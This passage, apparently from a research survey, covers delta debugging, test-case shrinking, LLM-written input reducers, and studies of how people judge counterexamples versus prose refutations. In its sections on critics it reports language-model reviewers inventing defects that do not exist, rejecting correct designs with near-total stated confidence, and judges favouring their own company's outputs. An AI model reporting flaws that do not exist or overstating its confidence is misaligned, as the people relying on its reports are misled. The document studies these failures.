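3. Otherwise, remove each part in turn and test what is left. If that still fails, discard the part for good and repeat from step 2 with the remaining parts.
4. Otherwise, split the input into twice as many parts and return to step 2. Stop when the parts are single elements and none can go.

Suppose a compiler crashes on line 7 of an eight-line program, and line 7 needs the block that line 1 opens and line 8 closes. The compiler then crashes only if all three lines are present.

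| Lines tested | Crash? | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4; 5–8 | no | split into four pairs |
| 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | no | remove one pair at a time |
| 3–8 | no | try removing another pair |
| 1–2 and 5–8 | yes | discard lines 3 and 4 |
| 1–2 and 7–8 | yes | discard lines 5 and 6 |
| 1; 2; 7; 8 | no | remove one line at a time |
| 2, 7, 8 | no | try removing another line |
| 1, 7, 8 | yes | discard line 2 |
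| 1, 8; 1, 7 | no | stop |

Hildebrandt and Zeller use an example with the same pattern and count 19 tests. Two repeat earlier ones, so the 17 in this table are enough.

In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n tests. For a 755-character C program that crashed the GCC compiler, that would be 572,290 tests. The reduction took 733. The first two tests cut the program to 188 characters, and the rest brought it down to 77.

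A 1-minimal input can still be very large. Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDiDact*, ran delta debugging byte by byte on a 95.4 KiB program that crashes an old version of GCC. After 232,803 tests it stopped at 45,061 bytes, not counting whitespace. No single remaining byte could be removed without losing the crash, but much of the program could still have been removed in larger pieces. For instance, removing one bracket of a pair breaks the program, while removing both may preserve the crash.

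Their own tool infers such pieces from the failing input. It inserts a space at different places, and wherever the failure persists, it assumes a boundary between two units. It looks for brackets in a similar way, as pairs that it can add or remove together but not singly. Without a language model or a C grammar, the tool reduced the same program to 151 bytes in 3,023 tests.

A small example shows where the savings come from. Suppose a compiler crashes on any valid call to a function named `trace`, and the input is

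`int count = 0; if (count > 100) { trace(count); }`

Deleting bytes reduces the code to `int count=0; if(count){trace(count);}`. A reducer that matches brackets can also remove the condition and unwrap the braces, which leaves `int count=0; trace(count);`. Shortening `count` to `t` in both places at once then gives `int t=0; trace(t);`.

### Shrinking in testing tools

Property-based testing tools check a claim on random inputs. The first counterexample they find is usually cluttered, so they minimise it, a process called shrinking. When the Python tool Hypothesis reports the list [1, 2, 3], it probably started from a list of about 20 elements with values like 349781419708474, according to its author (MacIver, 2015, *Some stuff on example simplification in Hypothesis*).

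In *SmartCheck*, Pike (2014) measured how much shrinking reduces counterexamples to a claim about five lists of 16-bit numbers. The claim is that if each list sums to less than 256, the total is less than 5 × 256. It is false because 16-bit numbers wrap around below −32,768. For example, if two lists each contain the single number −20,000 and the other three are empty, the total of −40,000 becomes 25,536. Two numbers are therefore enough to refute the claim, but without shrinking, the counterexamples from QuickCheck, a Haskell tool, contained 83 numbers on average. QuickCheck's standard shrinking reduced the average to 13, and Pike's own tool reduced it to 6.

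QuickCheck shrinks a failing value using a function that lists smaller versions of it. It moves to the first version that still fails, lists smaller versions of that one, and never goes back. Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, point out that the order of the list therefore matters. For the coins and the amount 31, starting the list of amounts with 16 leads to a different result from starting it with 6.

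Hypothesis instead records the random choices that produced the input, shortens that record, and generates a new input from it (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*). In the paper's example, a program crashes on trees in which the two branches at some point differ in height by more than one. Each 1 in the record creates a branching point, and each 0 creates a leaf. Hypothesis shortens a 25-digit record to 1010100, which describes a tree with three branching points. The first two each have a leaf on the left and the next branching point on the right, and the third has two leaves.

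Hypothesis reruns the generator at each shrinking step, so every shrunk input is one that the generator could have produced. If the generator for the cashier always includes a coin of value 1, shrinking can't remove it. The drawback is that shrinking also can't remove anything else the generator always includes. MacIver and Donaldson reduced C programs from a generator that adds at least 410 bytes of standard code. The results averaged 812 bytes with Hypothesis, 345 with a version of delta debugging and 120 with C-Reduce, a specialised reducer for C. On Python programs the three were about equal, at 71 to 76 bytes.

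The same tool can report different counterexamples to the same claim. MacIver (2020) discusses a test on three whole numbers for which Hypothesis has reported (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) and (−114, −114, −26354). The test depends on the last two digits of a long calculation, so one failing input is little help in finding a smaller one.

Trying all inputs in order of size is the sure way to find the smallest counterexample. Keles and colleagues did this to get a standard for judging shrinkers. Each of their test tasks pairs a planted bug with a claim that the bug makes false. The search found a minimum for all 53 tasks on one kind of search tree, but for only 34 of 58 on a more complicated kind. They note that the real measure of a shrinker is how long people take to debug using its output, which they did not study.

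### Reducers written by language models

A language model can shorten a failing input directly or write a program to do it. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, compared the two methods on 200 wrong programs for 20 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The median failing input was about 1 MB. They showed Alibaba's Qwen-Plus a ddmin reducer for a different problem and asked it to write one for each of the 20. With up to 60 seconds per input, the reducers succeeded on 95% of the inputs, and on those they removed an average of 89.1% of the data. Asking the model to print a shorter input worked for 40%, and the model calls cost $0.63 instead of $0.02.

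In one case, a reducer cut an input of more than 3 MB to three lines. The program being tested gets two sorted lists and has to find the element of the first that has no partner in the second. It works backwards from the largest elements and stops when either list runs out. This fails even when the first list contains only 1 and 2 and the second contains only 2. The program pairs the two 2s, stops, and never looks at the 1.

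One failure resembles the problem with the 25 coin. The reducer dropped some data and then renumbered the points of a network from 1 upwards. The bug depended on large point numbers, so renumbering hid it. The researchers fixed this by having the reducer rerun the test after renumbering and restore the old numbers if the bug no longer appeared.

They counted a reduction as successful if the wrong program and the reference solution still gave different outputs. This criterion includes no separate check that the smaller input obeys the problem's limits, so the 95% may include some invalid inputs.

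The researchers then had four models repair the programs. The table shows the percentage repaired within ten attempts.

| Model | No failing input shown | Full input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 8.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 53.8% is the relative rise in GLM-4-9B's repair rate, from 6.5% to 10%, which amounts to seven more programs. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the four models, repaired only one more program with the reduced input than with no input. A short counterexample was clearly better than a long one for three of these models, which are now old, but we can't infer from that how much a short one helps a person.

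### What the judge needs besides the input

A judge given the coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6 still has to know that the input is allowed, what the program prints, and why another answer is right.

The judge should check that the reduced input is within the limits, even if the original was valid. A reducer that tests only for failure may remove the 1 and leave an invalid input. The reduced input may also expose a different bug from the original. In that case it still refutes the claim that the program is correct, but it doesn't confirm the flaw that a model reported.

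The output has to come from running the program, because a model's prediction of it may be wrong. An execution trace, a record of the program's steps, helps the judge find the error. Here the trace has three steps: the cashier owes 6 and takes a 4, owes 2 and takes a 1, then owes 1 and takes a 1. The first step is the mistake, because the remaining 2 needs two more coins, while taking a 3 would have left 3, which needs only one.

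A similar input on which the program works can also help. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) extended delta debugging to isolate the difference between a passing and a failing input. With only the coins 1 and 4, the cashier pays 6 correctly. Adding the 3 causes the failure, so the judge can look for a better payment that uses the 3. Pike's tool can vary parts of a counterexample and report those that seem not to matter. For the amount 6, these would include any extra coins larger than 6.

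How hard it is to justify the expected answer depends on the direction of the error. If the program uses too many coins, a payment with fewer is certificate enough. Now suppose another program reports that three coins are enough to pay 22 with coins 1, 3, 4 and 10. The true minimum is four, for example 10 + 10 + 1 + 1, but showing this payment proves nothing, because a payment with three coins might exist as well. Somebody has to rule out all of them:

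- Three 10s make 30, which is too much.
- Two 10s leave 2, and no coin is worth 2.
- One 10 leaves 12, but two smaller coins make at most 8.
- Without a 10, three coins make at most 12.

With more coins, the number of cases can grow quickly, and no known type of short proof works for every coin system. It is often easier to make the program list the coins in its payment as well as how many there are. A program that wrongly claims three coins must then list coins that don't add up to 22, or list more than three. When larger answers are better, as in the knapsack problem, answers that are too low are easier to refute than answers that are too high. A selection worth $9 that fits refutes an answer of $8, but refuting an answer of $10 takes a proof that no selection worth $10 fits.

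On a small input, a brute-force program can confirm or refute the expected answer by listing every possibility. There are 91 ways to pay 31 with the original five coins, but only four ways to pay 6 with coins 1, 3 and 4: 3 + 3, 4 + 1 + 1, 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 and six 1s. A judge can check that list without trusting the program that produced it, which is useful because the slow programs that models write are often wrong. Brute force does not protect against a shared misreading of the problem. If the cashier had only one coin of each value, a brute-force program and a reference solution that both allowed an unlimited supply would give the same wrong answer, 3 + 3.

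Some failures occur only on large inputs. Suppose a program adds up a list of whole numbers, each from 0 to 100,000, in a variable that can hold at most 2,147,483,647. It gives a wrong sum only when the correct total exceeds this limit, so every failing input has at least 21,475 numbers. The judge can read a short program that prints the numbers, like those the models wrote for REFUTE, instead of the full list. If that program prints 100,000 copies of 100,000, the judge can see without running it that the correct sum is 10 billion, which exceeds the limit.

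## Human judges: checking a counterexample against reading an argument

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same flaw both as a counterexample and as a prose refutation, then measured how accurately, quickly and confidently they judged whether it was real. So the evidence on which is easier to judge is indirect. Some studies compare people who judge a program's outputs with people who only read its code. Others compare failing tests with written hints, but they measure how well students repair programs they already know are wrong.

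### Judging an output instead of a program

People who can't read a program can often still judge what it does. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) tested this with database queries in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. They had Codex, an OpenAI model, write several candidate queries for each plain-English question. To answer one question, a query must return the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. A wrong candidate makes one list of cat owners' first names and another of dog owners', then returns the names on both. If Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat, it returns "Alice", although neither student owns both. The mistake is hard to see in the query, but someone who has never written a query can spot it from this example.

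The researchers' program searches for a small database on which the most likely candidate queries give different outputs. The judge sees the question, the data and the outputs, and picks the output that looks correct. Because judges make mistakes, the program adjusts the candidates' probabilities rather than eliminating any. It initially assumes that a judge picks correctly 70% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Suppose two queries are equally likely and the judge has three options, including "none of the above". The judge then picks the right output with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. One answer favoring a query moves its odds from 1:1 to 8:1, and a second moves them to 64:1. Two conflicting answers leave the odds at 1:1.

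Eleven students with no computer science degree and no experience of the query language judged outputs for 240 questions. Their individual picks were right 72% of the time. When the program combined their picks, the query it selected was right for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. Database experts had written queries for the same questions years earlier, and 75% of those were right. On the hardest questions, the accuracy of the combined picks fell to 47%, compared with 36% for Codex and 50% for the experts.

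Two of the researchers used the same tool to decide which queries were correct, which may have biased their corrections towards errors that the tool makes visible. But they kept the experts' query whenever a question was ambiguous, and an author of the original dataset endorsed their corrections. The databases also had to be small. The students saw about eight records at a time, and some still complained about laborious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456.

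Programmers also benefit from concrete cases. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, gave 15 programmers three small Python tasks. Each task came with five suggested programs, one of them correct, and participants had to say which, if any, was right. They used a different assistant for each task. One only showed the five programs. With another, participants first saw two tests and judged whether each expected output was right. With the third, they saw only the test inputs and supplied the outputs themselves. The two assistants with tests then removed any program that contradicted the participant's answers.

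| | No tests | Judging expected outputs | Supplying expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness (0–1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mean time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Accuracy rose significantly only when participants judged expected outputs. Both kinds of test significantly reduced reported mental effort, while the differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. Participants who answered the tests correctly also had only three or four programs to choose from instead of five. This made the task easier, and the study can't separate that effect from any improvement in people's judgement.

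Some participants without tests tried to write their own. On one task, two of them did so and still chose a wrong program because they couldn't find an input that exposed its bug. A judge who receives a counterexample doesn't have to search for such an input.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals only written descriptions of eight data analyses by a language model, each with at least one flaw. They warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who did best. Even so, the participants didn't detect any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, half of the participants noticed that the model had tried only $1,000 when it was supposed to estimate how choosing the best price between $800 and $1,200 would affect sales.

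In a second survey, which used new analyses with the steps set out separately, eight of nine readers spotted the same kind of flaw. Only four of nine spotted it when each step also came with alternative methods. Some readers asked for concrete data to back up the results.

These readers had to find the flaws themselves, whereas the students in the database study chose between outputs on data selected to expose an error. We therefore can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from using examples instead of prose. But Virk and Liu's results are a reason not to assume that a non-expert can check an analysis just because it is explained clearly.

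### Engineers who receive a failing test

At Meta, language models write tests for risky code changes before the changes go into use. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for tests that pass on the old version of the program and fail on the new one. Such a test proves that the program's behaviour has changed, but not that the change is a bug. The engineer may have intended it, for example to change the order in which the cashier's program lists the coins.

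In September and October 2025, the researchers sent 41 engineers a short message that described a change in behaviour and asked whether they had intended it. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and four of these bugs would have caused serious failures. By this count, about 80% of the messages were false alarms. The engineers said they could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, so the researchers consider the time this takes negligible.

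The study supports the idea that people can tolerate many false alarms if each is quick to check. But the engineers estimated the checking times themselves, and no comparison group received the same warnings in the form of written arguments. The figures also depend on the engineers' judgement, since a real bug that someone mistook for an intended change would count as a false alarm.

### Reading arguments in mathematics

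People often misjudge mathematical arguments, even after years of training. Weber (2008) describes a study in which he and Lara Alcock asked 13 undergraduate mathematics majors to assess a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of those had a legitimate mathematical reason. In another study Weber reviews, participants initially did about as well as chance, then improved when the interviewers' questions made them reflect. He also cites interviews with 16 highly qualified school teachers, many of whom were ready to accept flawed arguments as proofs.

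Selden and Selden, in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, studied eight university students as they read four attempted proofs of the same theorem. The students tended to focus on surface features and had very limited ability to tell whether an argument was a proof.

A prose refutation in mathematics is also an argument, so people probably make similar mistakes when they judge one. But these studies are small and don't show how well the same people would have judged a counterexample. Students can misjudge counterexamples too, for instance by accepting 4 as a counterexample to the claim that every prime is odd.

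People can also accept a counterexample and keep believing the claim by treating the counterexample as an exception, so researchers in mathematics education have studied what makes a counterexample change students' minds. Sometimes treating it as an exception is correct, as with the claim that all primes are odd, which is true once 2 is excluded. But excluding the amount 6 doesn't save the claim that the greedy cashier always uses the fewest coins when the coins are 1, 3 and 4, because the cashier also uses too many at 10, paying 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 4 + 3 + 3.

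### Critics that report flaws that do not exist

Language models can find many real flaws and describe them in prose. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. It caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge. Contractors who compared the critiques also preferred CriticGPT's.

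A critic that objects to everything will catch every bug, so a high catch rate gives a judge little reason to believe a critic's objections. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs and found that they rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs.

A reviewer can correctly reject a faulty design but cite a defect that doesn't exist. The researchers therefore checked whether the explanation for each correct rejection named the real defect. Two language models from different companies compared the explanation with the specification, both versions of the design and the output of a failing simulation, and a third model settled disagreements. A person then checked the 50 explanations that the models had labelled as describing a nonexistent defect, and agreed with the label on 48.

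The two models agreed on 93% of the explanations, but the reported agreement score implies that they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Each model also favoured explanations by models from its own company.

The reviewers' stated confidence would often have misled a judge. Google's Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 designs. Models that gave very short answers reported near certainty in their verdicts but were wrong a sixth to a third of the time.

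Language models that check mathematical proofs can also reject sound arguments and accept ones with gaps. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that attempts open problems and has a language model criticise its proofs. On one problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees judged the final version correct apart from minor revisions. On another, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical assertion not proved in the cited papers.

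People don't reliably catch such errors by reading. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of a language model's ratings of teaching videos, then asked experts to review the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Teaching videos are very different from programs and proofs, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people handle written critiques.

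An explanation's format can also affect how much people trust it. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared three formats for a reviewer's explanations. Average trust ranged from 3.41 to 3.99 out of 5, but these scores don't measure whether people were better at recognising correct reviews. The source matters too. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of respondents said they initially trusted AI code changes less than human ones.

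*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a review by Fok and Weld, which concludes that explanations improve people's decisions only insofar as they help people verify the AI's advice. It also summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with the task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. If this also holds for reported flaws, a counterexample should help partly because people are more willing to check it than to check an argument.

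### Why a test filters out invented flaws

A true claim has no counterexamples, so any object a critic submits against it will fail one of the two checks. A prose refutation of a true claim can still sound convincing, like the earlier argument against the greedy cashier's method with American coins. But if the judge asks for an amount on which the method fails with those coins, the critic can't provide one because none exists.

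Suppose a critic reports 100 flaws, of which 20 are real, and the judge accepts all the real ones. If the judge reads the reports and rejects 44% of the invented flaws, about 45 get through, so fewer than a third of the accepted reports are real. If the judge instead asks for counterexamples and testing them rules out 95% of the invented flaws, only four get through, and 20 of the 24 accepted reports are real.

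The judge may miss some real flaws this way. If the critic finds a counterexample for only half of the real flaws, the judge accepts 14 reports, 10 of them real. A larger share of the accepted reports is real, but the judge misses the other 10 real flaws. The benchmark results for contest programs suggest that such losses can be large when the errors are subtle.

A critic may also find an input that makes a program fail but blame the wrong line, as some hardware reviewers blamed the wrong defect.

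### When the judge can't rely on the test

A judge can still accept an invented flaw if they can't check whether a proposed counterexample meets the claim's conditions. Suppose a function inside a program crashes when it receives an empty list, but every part of the program that calls the function checks for empty lists first. A judge who calls the function directly will see a real crash, but no user could trigger it, because the running program never passes the function an empty list, just as it never reaches the loop state with i = −5.

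*PROBE* (2026), which tests coding agents on finding bugs, allows a reviewer to report only low confidence if the demonstration replaces parts of the program with stand-ins or calls private functions directly, or if the reviewer isn't sure that the program's maintainers would consider the behaviour a bug. A reviewer who bases high confidence on having tried to disprove the bug must also have read every caller that could plausibly produce or block the input.

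Under the same rules, a report that rests only on reasoning can't receive more than low confidence. This guards against persuasive but made-up arguments, but it also gives low confidence to sound arguments about bugs that are hard to reproduce. The rule is a design decision, and *PROBE* doesn't use it to measure how accurately people judge either kind of report.

A judge can also accept a wrong expected output. One task set by Fakhoury and colleagues was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the expected output accepted it, but when participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3. The researchers point out that people might not have caught the error if the assistant had suggested 3.

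One test had a more obvious mistake, and everyone who had to judge its expected output rejected it. The test expected a program to accept "Hello_world" as two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Wrong outputs are probably most dangerous when the judge is likely to make the same mistake. In this system, a wrong answer also removed the correct program from the list.

Such errors are common when a weak model writes the tests. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, had the small model GPT-4o-mini write tests to expose errors in students' programs. Only 66% of the tests failed on the student's program and passed on the reference solution. Another 24% failed on both, so a student who trusted one of them could have broken code that worked. The remaining 10% exposed no error. A teacher could have removed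 all the bad tests by running each test on both programs before showing it to the student.

Running valid tests isn't always enough either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied AI judges that read a proposed answer and a critic's comments on it. When the judges accepted a wrong answer to a coding problem, they had run only the proposer's or critic's tests in 35% to 70% of cases. People might make the same mistake, though this study didn't test them.

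### What an explanation can add

The amount 6 shows that the greedy cashier can fail with coins 1, 3 and 4, but not how often or how badly. Readers can learn from an explanation that the cashier fails at every amount from 6 upwards that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and uses exactly one coin too many each time. At these amounts the cashier pays with 4s and two 1s, but could replace one 4 and the two 1s with two 3s. A programmer can repair the method by adding this swap. At all other amounts the cashier already uses the fewest coins possible, because no coin is worth more than 4.

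A judge can test this explanation with amounts such as 10 and 14, but needs the argument to be sure it covers every amount. Without the explanation, a programmer might add a special rule for the amount 6 and leave the other failures unfixed.

A hint may help students more than a failing test. Heickal and Lan analysed 6,693 submissions by 215 students in an introductory Python course. After a failed submission, a student could receive a test written by the model, a short hint in plain language, or no feedback from the model. All students also saw which of the teacher's tests they had passed.

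Students who received hints were more likely to solve the problem eventually, with an odds ratio of 2.33 compared with no AI feedback. If 80% of students succeeded without feedback, that ratio would mean about 90% succeeded with hints. Heickal and Lan found no significant association between receiving failing tests and success. Even valid tests were not associated with fewer further attempts, and they suspect that beginners lack the debugging skills to use them well.

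These results don't show that hints are easier to judge. Counterexamples are best for showing that a program is wrong, and the students already knew that theirs were. Many of the tests were also faulty. GPT-4.1 rated 92.5% of a sample of hints as helpful, but the hints didn't have to pass a check as strict as running a test against a reference solution. The researchers assigned the feedback at random, but only after failed submissions, so they describe the results as associations rather than effects of the feedback.

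*Dynamic Witnesses for Static Type Errors (or, Ill-Typed Programs Usually Go Wrong)* (2016) describes an experiment that comes closer to presenting the same flaw in two forms. The flaws are type errors, such as trying to add a number to a list. In one program, a function meant to add up a list returns an empty list instead of 0 when it reaches the end. The compiler's message points to a different line, where the function calls itself. The researchers' tool instead runs the function on the list 1, 2 and shows the steps until the function tries to add 2 to an empty list.

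During an exam, sixty students had to explain and fix the error in each of four programs, given either the compiler's message or the steps of a failing run. Graders marked answers as correct 10–30% more often when the students had seen the failing run. However, only two of the eight comparisons were statistically significant, and the researchers couldn't measure how long the students took. A compiler message is also much shorter than a good prose refutation, and for some of these programs it pointed to the wrong place.

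In *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019), 69.4% of 134 student respondents said that small databases on which their queries failed had helped them understand or fix a bug. *Effective Feedback for Introductory CS Theory* (2020) reports that a class given counterexamples to its wrong answers did better on average on five questions than a control class. Neither result shows whether a written explanation would have helped more.

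A critic writing in prose can also describe flaws that no failing run will show. About 1% of the student programs in *Dynamic Witnesses for Static Type Errors (or, Ill-Typed Programs Usually Go Wrong)* had a type error in code that no input could reach. The error was harmless at the time, but somebody could later make the code reachable by accident. Other examples are gaps in the proof of a true claim and the failure to consider holidays in an analysis of sales peaks, one of the flaws that most of Virk and Liu's participants missed. They generally noticed explicit errors more often than omissions, so a critic that points out what is missing could help a judge a great deal.

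### Giving the judge both

A counterexample and an explanation serve different purposes, so a judge might do best with both. The few studies that combine them have mixed results. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, divided 46 programming students into three groups. One group learned which tests had failed, another also saw the expected and actual outputs, and the third received hints as well. Knowing only which tests had failed didn't help enough, and adding hints to the outputs had no detectable effect on performance. With about 15 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

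*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) tested the combination of a counterexample and an explanation at the engineering company Bosch. Participants first saw the output of a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations of a requirement, and then an explanation of its counterexample. All 13 said the explanation made them more confident that they understood the problem, and a majority thought it could save time. The study recorded their opinions but didn't measure how often they were right, and greater confidence is a drawback if the explanation is wrong.

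*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) measured how accurately participants judged whether proposed program repairs were correct, with or without an explanation from the tool that had written them. Participants took about the same time either way, and they were more accurate with explanations on five of six real-world bugs. Two of those five had incorrect repairs, so people weren't simply accepting anything that came with an explanation. On the sixth, accuracy fell because the explanation made people more cautious and they wanted more information.

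An example can also help people notice that an explanation is wrong. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), people rated a language model's explanations of pairs of similar inputs on which a program behaves differently. One pair was the same date in the years 199 and 200, which the program printed as "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05". The model's explanation of this pair contained an invented detail, and most participants disagreed that the explanation was accurate or useful. They could compare it with the two printed dates, which someone reading only the explanation could not have done.
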